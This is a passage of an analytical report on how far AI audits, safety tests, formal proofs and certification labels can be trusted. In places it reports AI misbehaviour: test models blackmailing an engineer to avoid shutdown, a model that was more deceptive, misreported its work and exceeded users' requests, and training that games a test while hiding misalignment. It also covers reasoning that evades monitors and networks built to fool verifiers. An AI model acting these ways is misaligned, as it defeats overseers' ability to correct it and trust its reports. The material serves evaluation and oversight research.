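AAL-2, "moderate assurance", gives the auditor the company's full safety cases, records of past incidents, and samples of the training and testing logs. The auditor can also test the model with every safeguard removed. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for models that deliberately underperform, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers get. The auditor could then report having reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure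 for this product. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The audit does not cover whatever the auditor did not sample, and it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

An auditor at AAL-3, "high assurance", stays for years, sees the inner workings of every model, watches major decisions as the company makes them and can interview anyone relevant. The funding has to come from outside the company. With good records of computing use, the auditor could state that the company had run no secret training above an agreed size. Most concealment would fail, but a company could still succeed by corrupting the monitoring equipment or colluding with others, and nobody would notice hardware tampered with before it arrived.

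AAL-4, "very high assurance", assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. It is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties. Several separate teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could confirm that a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even after allowing for attempts to evade them. The remaining risks are a way of cheating that no expert has thought of and an unknown flaw in long-trusted cryptography.

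| Level | Length of engagement | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

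Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few companies furthest ahead. They also propose attaching conditions to every finding, which would lapse automatically if any condition stopped holding. For example, a scan reader's certificate might lapse the day the developer changed the threshold for raising a flag.

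The scheme's great merit is that readers can tell from each level what the auditor took on trust. "AAL-1" means that the assessor did not try to rule out lying, whereas a hospital that reads only "independently assessed" has to guess whether the assessor considered it. But the levels rank audits by access and effort, not by measured catch rate. Auditors with more access should catch more faults, though a hospital would need to know how many more to repeat the calculation in the worked example.

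### Unreliable tools inside AI companies

Anthropic already uses an immature technique without relying on it heavily. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on models in use. Its interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

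There is good reason to use them anyway. The established way to monitor a model is to read its output and written reasoning, and Lindsey fears that this will become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The case for waiting depends on existing checks continuing to work in the meantime, and these may not.

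The new monitors are not yet proven replacements. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. But a monitor that misses most problems can still catch a few, and it does no harm if staff keep their other monitors running. Engineers who know how often a tool fails are less likely to be misled than customers who know only that it exists. Lindsey's published caveat is useful for the same reason, but only to people who read it.

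OpenAI has applied an immature technique to a harder decision, whether to continue training. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Eight days later, with the pause still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the documents that OpenAI thought developers should require before continuing certain training runs. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways with each advance.

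According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases by November, along with reviews at each stage of a model's progress. One review comes before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release. Evidence too weak to justify a public release may be enough for staff use, where fewer people are exposed and problems can be found before the next review. Staged reviews therefore limit both what a company says and what it does when its evidence is weak.

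OpenAI also says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A company has little reason to invent such delays, and they suggest that the reviews sometimes change decisions, though they don't show that the reviews change the right ones. Leveson's objection also applies in full, because the people arguing that a model is safe to release work for a company that wants to release it.

Outsiders may help with that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and talk to its employees. The pilot also has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Several of these features resemble what Brundage and colleagues expected of AAL-2.

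### Whether the caveats survive

Limiting what an audit claims does little good if readers ignore the limits. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access". If a salesperson drops that phrase, the rest says that auditors found no evidence of a danger, and a headline writer may report that as a pass. A buyer who sees AAL-3 on one product and AAL-1 on another may well think the first is safer, when the auditor may only have examined it more thoroughly. Crash-test stars, which car buyers seem to understand, rate the car rather than the thoroughness of the test. Experiments on multi-level labels can show how much of a grade people take in, and the argument for claiming less depends heavily on the results.

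The two ways of starting early also conflict. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a signal simple enough for buyers to act on, while Brundage and colleagues want each finding to be presented with its conditions. A developer that pays for an assessment in order to sell a product will prefer the simple signal, and has good reason to display the badge more prominently than the conditions.

The market for lemons could then reappear among the certificates. On the rough estimates above, an AAL-2 audit costs at least $400,000 more than an AAL-1 audit. If buyers cannot tell the two certificates apart, paying for the higher one gains a developer no sales, and most developers will buy the cheaper one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that companies tend to treat the regulatory minimum as the goal. Companies could easily treat an entry-level certificate the same way and stop at the first stage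 unless a regulator or a large customer insisted on the second.

Auditors at the lowest level are also the least protected from their clients. Brundage and colleagues ask only for standard disclosure of conflicts of interest at AAL-1. They add cooling-off periods and less dependence on any one client at AAL-2, and forbid payment by the company from AAL-3 upwards. So the audits that were achievable when they wrote relied most on the company's word and had the weakest guarantees of independence. They recognise this danger and propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose an oversight body, modelled on the one that oversees American accountants, that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest comparing certifiers' verdicts for consistency. An early start without these protections would be much riskier than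 the one either group has in mind.

The safest limits work even when people never read them. A staged review keeps a model away from the public whether or not the public has heard of safety cases. If a certificate lapses when the product changes, a purchasing office only has to check that it is still valid, without reading it closely. That still requires someone to keep a register of certificates and the developer to report its updates.

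## How much do partial tests and proofs establish?

A hospital that has checked a certificate's date and version still has to decide how much the test or proof behind it shows. If the test found no failures, the hospital can calculate this statistically.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs a product *n* times and it never fails. If the product really fails at a rate of *q* per use, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline rate is the solution of

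(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A product that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. It may be far more reliable than that, but the tester can't tell from these trials.

A product that fails once in 1,000 uses will get through 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in 20. The 95% in the bound is the chance that such a product fails at least once in the trials, not the chance that a product that passes is safe. If a developer tests 20 versions that are all this faulty, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a clean run, and the developer can publish that result. A buyer who doesn't know about the other 19 will take it as stronger evidence than it is.

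A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 630. If the developer then fixes the fault, the earlier trials tested a different version, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

This kind of testing mostly can't rule out rare disasters. It takes three million trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million. Boeing's analysis gave the 787's battery a failure rate too low for anyone to confirm this way before the aircraft entered service. Boeing had to derive the figure by reasoning about the design, and that reasoning relied on the nail test.

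The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 30 scans 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but they are evidence about only 30 scans. Small groups of patients cause a similar problem. Suppose the 2,000 test scans in the earlier example included 30 from children with bleeds, and the tool found all 30. The upper bound on its miss rate in children is then about 10%, higher than the 6% of bleeds it missed overall. If the test included no children, it could not put a bound on the miss rate in children, however many adult scans it included.

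### What a robustness proof covers

A proof can cover more cases than any tester could run. For image classifiers, a standard requirement is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image never change its label. In symbols, for a particular image *x*₀ and a limit *ε*,

for all *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ *ε*: argmaxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) = argmaxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*₀).

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the score the classifier gives to label *i*, so argmaxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the label with the highest score. The expression ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The requirement is therefore that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than *ε*.

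Even a tiny *ε* covers a huge number of images. If each pixel of a 256 × 256 greyscale scan can go up or down by one shade or stay as it is, there are 3^65,536 possible images (away from pure black and white), a number with more than 31,000 digits. But a radiologist could not tell most of these images apart, and the next patient's scan is almost certainly not among them. The requirement leaves out most of what the hospital cares about:

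- It does not require the label of *x*₀ to be right. If the tool misses the bleed in *x*₀, the proof guarantees that it also misses the bleed in every nearby image.
- It covers one image at a time. Engineers who prove it for all 2,000 test scans have covered 2,000 small neighbourhoods.
- It covers only one kind of change. If the patient's head tilts by a few degrees, many pixels change by much more than one shade.
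- It does not cover the software around the classifier, such as the program that resizes the scan.

The most useful requirement to prove would be that the tool flags every bleed, but engineers cannot state it because nobody can define a bleed exactly in terms of pixels. That is a large part of why developers train a network for this job instead of writing rules.

Even the narrow proof can be wrong. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. In the format most programs use, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. Many verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, don't model this rounding accurately. The errors are tiny, but they can change which label scores highest when the top two scores are almost equal.

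*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding error can make a verifier's results wrong in practice. For an existing network, Jia and Rinard searched efficiently for images that disproved a verifier's robustness claims. They also designed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. The designed networks should worry a regulator more, since a dishonest developer could build one and sell it with a proof attached. To fix the fault, Jia and Rinard conclude, a verifier has to model the rounding accurately or leave a safe margin for it.

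### Bugs in verified software

Proofs have a longer record for software whose requirements engineers can write exactly. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data even when some of them crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems with published machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Through code review and testing, it found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

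The location of the bugs is as important as their number. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, quotes the finding by Fonseca and colleagues that the bugs lay where verified parts met other components. They were in the specifications, in the layer connecting the proved code to the rest of the machine, and in auxiliary tools. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

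A proof therefore seems to work well for the part it covers. But the whole system runs on an operating system that nobody has proved correct, and people write the specification by hand. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, adds that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. For instance, if a specification allows a system to carry out a request twice, a bank customer's payment could go through twice even if the proof were flawless.

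Engineers disagree about how much the proofs achieved. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026), which presents a different way of specifying protocols, points out that none of the three projects reported finding a bug in the original protocols or their implementations. On this view, the projects produced new specifications and proofs with bugs of their own. But a proof that finds no bugs can still be valuable, because it may rule out faults that people would otherwise have to worry about. A hand-written proof can contain mistakes that a machine-checked proof would expose. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) notes that a protocol called EPaxos came with a formal specification and a hand-written safety proof, yet someone found a safety bug in it several years later.

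Sixteen bugs in three systems may also be a good record. Fonseca and colleagues did not compare the three with similar unverified systems. Antithesis, which sells software testing and so has little reason to praise competing methods, thinks that implementing a protocol of this kind without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs. It also warns that the finished code depends on the programmers' assumptions, even when the design is sound.

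In 2026, fully proving working code still took a lot of work, and many developers settled for weaker evidence. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating several AI agents, reports that IronFleet took more than ten person-years of proof work. The makers of the databases TiDB and CockroachDB publish formal specifications without proving that their code follows them. The evidence for S-Bus is also partial. Its developers checked every case for up to four agents and proved the abstract algorithm for any number. They also proved some properties of data types that match the structure of those in the real program, but left a proof of the program itself for later.

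A salesperson could describe almost any of this as "formally verified". A buyer should ask whether the proof covers the design or the code, and what connects the two. It would take experiments to learn how buyers react to the word "proved".

AI may greatly reduce the work needed for proofs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent advances AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If AI can do that, ten person-years of routine proof work may soon seem a small obstacle. Somebody would still have to decide what to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of "gives the patient good advice". For chatbots and AI agents, most of the evidence therefore comes from tests.

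### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues note that models that can help with such work still sometimes fail at easy tasks. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

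Kelly and colleagues gave each question six times to each of 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged about 97% on a single try, and if their errors fell at random, they would meet that requirement only about 60% of the time. They did much better than that because many of their errors were repeated failures on the same few questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

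These two kinds of error need different tests. If a model always fails a question, asking it once will expose the fault, provided the tester thinks of the question. If the model fails one time in six, a tester who asks once will miss the fault five times in six.

Testers may not think of the question that exposes a failure. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. A tester who wrote only those three would have concluded that most models could do the task.

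Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had got wrong, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual human testers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, so on a single try the best models were probably at least as accurate as a person.

People and models made different mistakes, though. Across 19 types of task, models tended to do worse on the ones people found easier. People did best on questions about pictures, where models did worst, and about 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model that does well in mathematics can count the cups on a table, although an employer can usually assume this of someone who passed a difficult exam.

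A score also applies only to the settings the tester used. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the consistency measure at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low setting. A company that buys the model for its best score and then turns the reasoning down to save money will get consistency closer to the lower score. Some models, including Gemini 4 Neon, hardly changed, so a buyer cannot guess how large the drop will be.

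### When the same score means different answers

Consistency matters most when an organisation acts on individual answers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable setups, which varied details such as whether the instructions included examples. The setups' accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. A purchasing office comparing only accuracy would call the setups interchangeable, even though 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the setup.

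Agreement between setups was not much of a safeguard. For 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label, but the human coders had given a different one. Yorke also ran one setup five times without changing anything, and 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once. These repeats came about five months after the main experiment, so changes to the model in between could explain some of the differences between setups and repeats.

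An evaluator can also raise the reported accuracy without improving any answers. When Yorke dropped every question on which the setups disagreed, one setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%. An office that uses the tool still has to deal with ambiguous cases like these, and the 79% figure is much too high for them.

How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. The same five topics were the most common under every setup, although the top two changed places under three of them. A researcher who wants a rough picture of what Parliament discussed could reasonably rely on any of the eight setups, but someone using the labels to send each letter from the public to the right department could not, at least without checking them. Passing a test for the first use would be a poor reason to trust the tool for the second.

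### Training to the test

Developers can also change a product specifically to pass a test, and its score then stops being a good guide to anything beyond that test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. One of the company's tests puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across three such dilemmas.

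The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and more of those examples reduced it to about 1%. The problem was almost solved as measured by this test, but the training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered situations the training had not imitated.

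They then tried a less direct approach, training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, so that the AI was not the one being tempted. This gave the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the training data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Two models could therefore have nearly identical test scores but differ in how well they behaved elsewhere, and someone who saw only the scores could not tell which model behaved better.

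Claude Sonnet 4.5, a product that Anthropic sold, shows a similar pattern. It was trained on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Other differences between the two models may have contributed, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. In the worked example, suppose developers of defective scan readers train them on cases like those in the check until the check catches only 10% of them instead of 50%, and the training fixes nothing else. The check then fails defective and sound tools at the same rate, so passing is no evidence that a tool is sound, and the chance that a passing tool is defective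 stays at 20%. But 900 tools now pass instead of 820, which a careless reader might mistake for progress.

Training of this kind need not be dishonest. Developers should fix the faults they find, and training on examples of a fault is an obvious way to start. Kutasov and colleagues think this is sensible for narrow problems, such as a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards. But it is a mistake to then use the same test as evidence that a broader problem has gone. Assessors can guard against this by keeping some tests that the developer has never seen and that differ in kind from the known ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a secret test is an imperfect sample of ordinary use.

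### A release that a test stopped

Despite all these weaknesses, testing models still seems worthwhile. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, after it fell short in the company's own safety and alignment tests.

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

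Nobody has published a catch rate for these tests, so they are immature by the standards of this subject. They could still be used to stop a release, because a fail can be strong evidence of a defect even when the test misses many defective tools. In the worked example, the check fails 180 tools, of which 100 are defective. A fail therefore raises the chance of a defect from 20% to about 56%, while a pass lowers it only to 12.2%. If the check wrongly failed 1% of sound tools instead of 10%, a fail would raise the chance to about 93%, but a pass would still leave it at about 11% because the check would miss just as many defective tools.

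If a test seldom raises false alarms, a developer can put a lot of weight on a failing result, even if the test misses half of all faults. False alarms are also much easier to check for than missed faults. When a test suggests that a model misreported its work, an engineer can compare the report with the record of what the model did, but has no similar record to consult for a fault that the test missed.

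The case is limited evidence for testing in general. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and nothing in the reports suggests that an outsider could have forced the same result. The tests may also not have been the only reason for the decision. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's test models had been involved in several incidents that summer, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive had also joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. A company under less pressure might have released the same model with the same test results.

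The delay also did less harm than delays often do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so customers already had a recent model and were only waiting for improvements. A hospital waiting for its first tool of a given kind has nothing similar to use in the meantime, and a developer with only one product may go out of business during the wait.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the series, came first in Kelly and colleagues' ranking, with 92.4% on the consistency measure. This score is good evidence that the model can answer easy questions reliably, but no evidence about whether it reports its own work honestly, one of the two things that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

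## Do certificates and labels raise trust too far?

Few people who use an AI product see its test results in this much detail. A patient or a job applicant is more likely to see a badge on a web page and have to guess how much to trust it. Researchers have tested how people respond to such badges in experiments, mostly with invented AI products.

A badge can justify some extra trust. In the worked example, a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to 12.2%. To detect false confidence, researchers need to compare what people believe or do with how good the product is, or at least with what the badge is evidence of. Most of these experiments used invented products, which have no real quality to compare with, so they can show only whether trust rose.

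### How much trust rises

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census on age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated both systems again, assuming they had earned it.

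Average trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49.4 to 58.5, and in the low-stakes systems from 66.7 to 73.3. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. The label's effect is hard to determine because no group gave a second rating without it. People who answer a question, read a description of a certificate, and then answer the same question again may guess what the researchers expect.

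*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. Participants imagined applying to a company that used MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. The researchers measured trust in MyJob's competence and trust in its goodwill separately, each on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first study, with 128 people, a simple label raised trust in competence by 0.95 points, trust in goodwill by 0.84 and the intention to use such systems by 1.10.

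The second study, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points, and the detailed one by 2.63. The simple label's effect was more than twice as large as in the first study, even though the label, the fictional system and the method of recruiting people through social media were the same. The 95% ranges for the two estimates (0.52 to 1.38 in the first study and 1.75 to 2.36 in the second) don't overlap, so the difference probably wasn't due to chance alone.

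The third study is the best guide to the size of the effect because it had 846 participants and its sample resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Trust in competence averaged 5.06 with the detailed label and 4.27 without it. The effect was about the same for a hiring system as for a music recommender, but Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect where the stakes were high.

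These reactions were reasonable. Participants in the third study rated the system more highly after reading that a panel of experts had verified that it met criteria for trustworthy AI, and they had almost no other information about it. De Almeida and colleagues showed that people believe an assessor who sounds credible, but a real assessor may or may not deserve that belief.

### Seals that changed nothing

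By contrast, the preregistered online study *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) also measured behaviour, though only in a hypothetical choice. They asked 520 people in Germany how much of an imagined €100,000 inheritance an adviser should invest. One group got FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information about its quality. A second read that TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, had certified FinBot's processes. A third read that a mathematical proof had shown that FinBot worked correctly. The fourth got a certified human adviser.

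On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in FinBot averaged 3.16 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, differences well within the range of chance. The average sums invested, in the same order, were €51,673, €54,454 and €56,020, which did not differ significantly either. The median was €65,000 in the proof group and €50,000 in the other two AI groups. Tausch and colleagues see this as a hint that seals may affect behaviour without affecting reported trust.

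The experiment was too small to settle that. Each group had only about 130 people, and the amounts they invested varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,000. The 95% range for the effect of the proof on the average investment therefore runs from a decrease of roughly €3,000 to an increase of roughly €12,000. An increase of €12,000 would be nearly a quarter of what the first group invested, enough to matter to a bank. The money was also imaginary, so nobody could lose anything by being careless.

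The scales differ between studies, but it is possible to compare the changes as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers:

| Study | People | Assurance shown | Change in trust | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | Label | +9.1 | 9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | Label | +6.6 | 7% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first study | 128 | Simple label | +0.95 | 16% |
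| De Almeida and colleagues, second study | 232 | Simple label | +2.06 | 34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second study | 232 | Detailed label | +2.63 | 44% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third study | 846 | Detailed label | +0.79 | 13% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 259 | Certificate | −0.10 | −2.5% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 262 | Proof | −0.12 | −3% |

The figures from de Almeida and colleagues are for trust in competence, and those from Tausch and colleagues include only the two groups in each comparison.

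One possible explanation for the disagreement is that a seal raises trust only in things that people rate below some threshold. Tausch and colleagues describe this idea, which comes from 2020 research on web seals by Adam and colleagues. The Swiss survey fits it, since trust rose more in the high-stakes systems, where it started lower. If the explanation is right, seals raise trust most in products that people already doubt, which helps when the doubts are mistaken and does harm when they are correct. But it does not obviously explain the FinBot result, since FinBot's starting score of 3.16 out of 5 left plenty of room to rise.

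Tausch and colleagues chose TÜV because people in Germany know it well, so distrust of the issuer is not an obvious explanation either. They suggest participants may not have understood the proof, or may have based their decisions on something else, such as a liking for round numbers.

The wording may also have mattered. People in the certificate group read that certification did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, and people in the proof group read that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in its work. De Almeida and colleagues attached no such warning to their label. Perhaps the caveats led people to trust the seals less, which would be encouraging for Brundage and colleagues' plan to attach conditions to every audit finding. Tausch and colleagues did not test this, since no group saw the same seals without the caveats, but the experiment would be cheap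 and useful.

Words that imply quality may have little effect when no assessor backs them. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable" (2024)* reports an experiment that compared those two descriptions of AI in cars and initially recruited 617 people online. The results went against most of the researchers' preregistered predictions.

### What people think a seal covers

An accurate seal can still mislead people who think it covers more than it does. In the early days of online shopping, accountants offered a seal called WebTrust to shops whose business and security practices they had checked. As Tausch and colleagues recount, Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that the seal also raised shoppers' expectations of product quality, which it did not cover. Houston and Taylor called this an expectation gap, closely related to the one that auditors face.

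The Digital Trust Label could easily cause the same mistake. It has 35 criteria: 12 for security, 8 for data protection, 9 for reliability and 6 for fair user interaction. A patient who hears that a diagnostic AI has passed on "reliability" may think that its diagnoses are usually right. But the reliability criterion that Scharowski and colleagues give as an example is that the provider must do what is needed to keep the service running. A tool that is available day and night could meet that criterion and still miss half of all tumours.

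Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label. Some pointed out that it did not cover how well a system performs, and warned that without accuracy figures it could lead to "blind trust". The interviewers also checked whether each criterion meant what people had expected. It did for 11 of the 12 on security, 9 on data protection and 8 on reliability, but for only 2 on fair user interaction, which includes equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data.

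The survey gives a rough idea of how many people might trust a label beyond what they think it covers. Of the 302 respondents, 214 said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, but only 167 agreed that the label addressed their concerns. So at least 47 people, or about 16%, said a label would make them more likely to accept a decision but did not agree that it addressed their concerns. This is closer to evidence of false confidence than a higher trust score is. It isn't proof, because a label that covers some of a person's worries could reasonably make them a little more willing to accept a decision.

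A more direct test would be to tell two groups about the same diagnostic AI, mention a data-protection seal to only one, and ask both how often they think its diagnoses are right. Any difference between the groups' answers would be an expectation gap, because the seal is not evidence that the diagnoses are accurate.

Mathematical proofs may be especially prone to this kind of misreading. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted verification, although they understood verification seals least. In the FinBot experiment, the proof raised people's rating of how well they understood the adviser's workings, purpose and limits from 2.95 to 3.30 on the 5-point scale. This was the only clear effect of assurance before participants learned how the investment had turned out.

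Tausch and colleagues treat this clearer picture as a benefit, since people need some idea of how a system works to use it well. But they measured how sure people felt about their picture, not whether it was correct, and participants had learned little about how FinBot picks investments. The proof they had in mind was also quite narrow. One part of it can be written as

for all customers *x*: RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*)),

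where *f*(*x*) is the portfolio that FinBot recommends. A customer who dislikes risk is certain to get a low-risk portfolio, but it may be a badly chosen one that loses money every year. Participants read that the proof gave formal guarantees of FinBot's "correct functioning", which an investor could easily take to include good returns. A stronger feeling of understanding is therefore a worrying result, even though it did not lead people to report more trust.

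More detail on a label does not necessarily prevent such misreadings. In the second study by de Almeida and colleagues, the list of seven requirements raised trust in competence by a further 0.55 points over the simple label. Participants learned which subjects the assessors had considered, but not how well MyJob had done on any of them. De Almeida and colleagues conclude that comprehensive information is important for building trust. Anyone who wants trust to match the evidence would learn more from a study of labels that also list what nobody assessed.

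Some evidence suggests that people consider who issued a certificate and what it covers. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that a company's self-certification and code of conduct had a negligible effect on how trustworthy people thought its AI was. For high-risk uses, people put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the development process or the company's management system. This preference is sensible, and it should worry companies that hope to reassure patients with a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001. For low-risk uses, management certificates seemed to work best. But people can act on these preferences only if the badge makes clear what kind of certificate it is.

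### Grades, and products with no label

A label with several levels could help people trust some products more and others less. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green traffic-light label. A better colour increased trust, acceptance, the intention to use the product and the price people would pay. Advertising slogans did not affect trust, with or without a label.

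People can therefore take in a three-level grade, which supports publishing more than a pass or a fail. But Pfeuffer's colours rated the product, so they were easier to interpret than Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which rate the audit. Pfeuffer's participants also saw every colour several times in one session, so they could notice the differences much more easily than someone who buys a fridge once every ten years.

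Pfeuffer assigned the colours to products at random, and participants knew only that they stood for how well a product met the seven European requirements overall. She set no thresholds because, in her opinion, sufficient objective criteria for such levels do not yet exist. This was reasonable for an experiment on perception. But if she is right, an agency that introduced such a label now could shift people's trust just as effectively, with very little evidence to justify the shift.

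Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted products with a green light more and those with a red light less. They could not have known that the colours were random, and someone who understands why trustworthiness matters has good reason to use a label presented as a measure of it. Public education about AI may therefore increase both the benefit of sound labels and the harm from unsound ones.

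People rated products with no label about the same as products with a yellow light, which Pfeuffer calls a bias towards the middle. If labels are voluntary, this gives the developer of a poor product a good reason to avoid assessment, because buyers will treat the unlabelled product as if it had a yellow light instead of a red one. It also means that without labels, people still give products some trust by default, including some products that do not deserve it.

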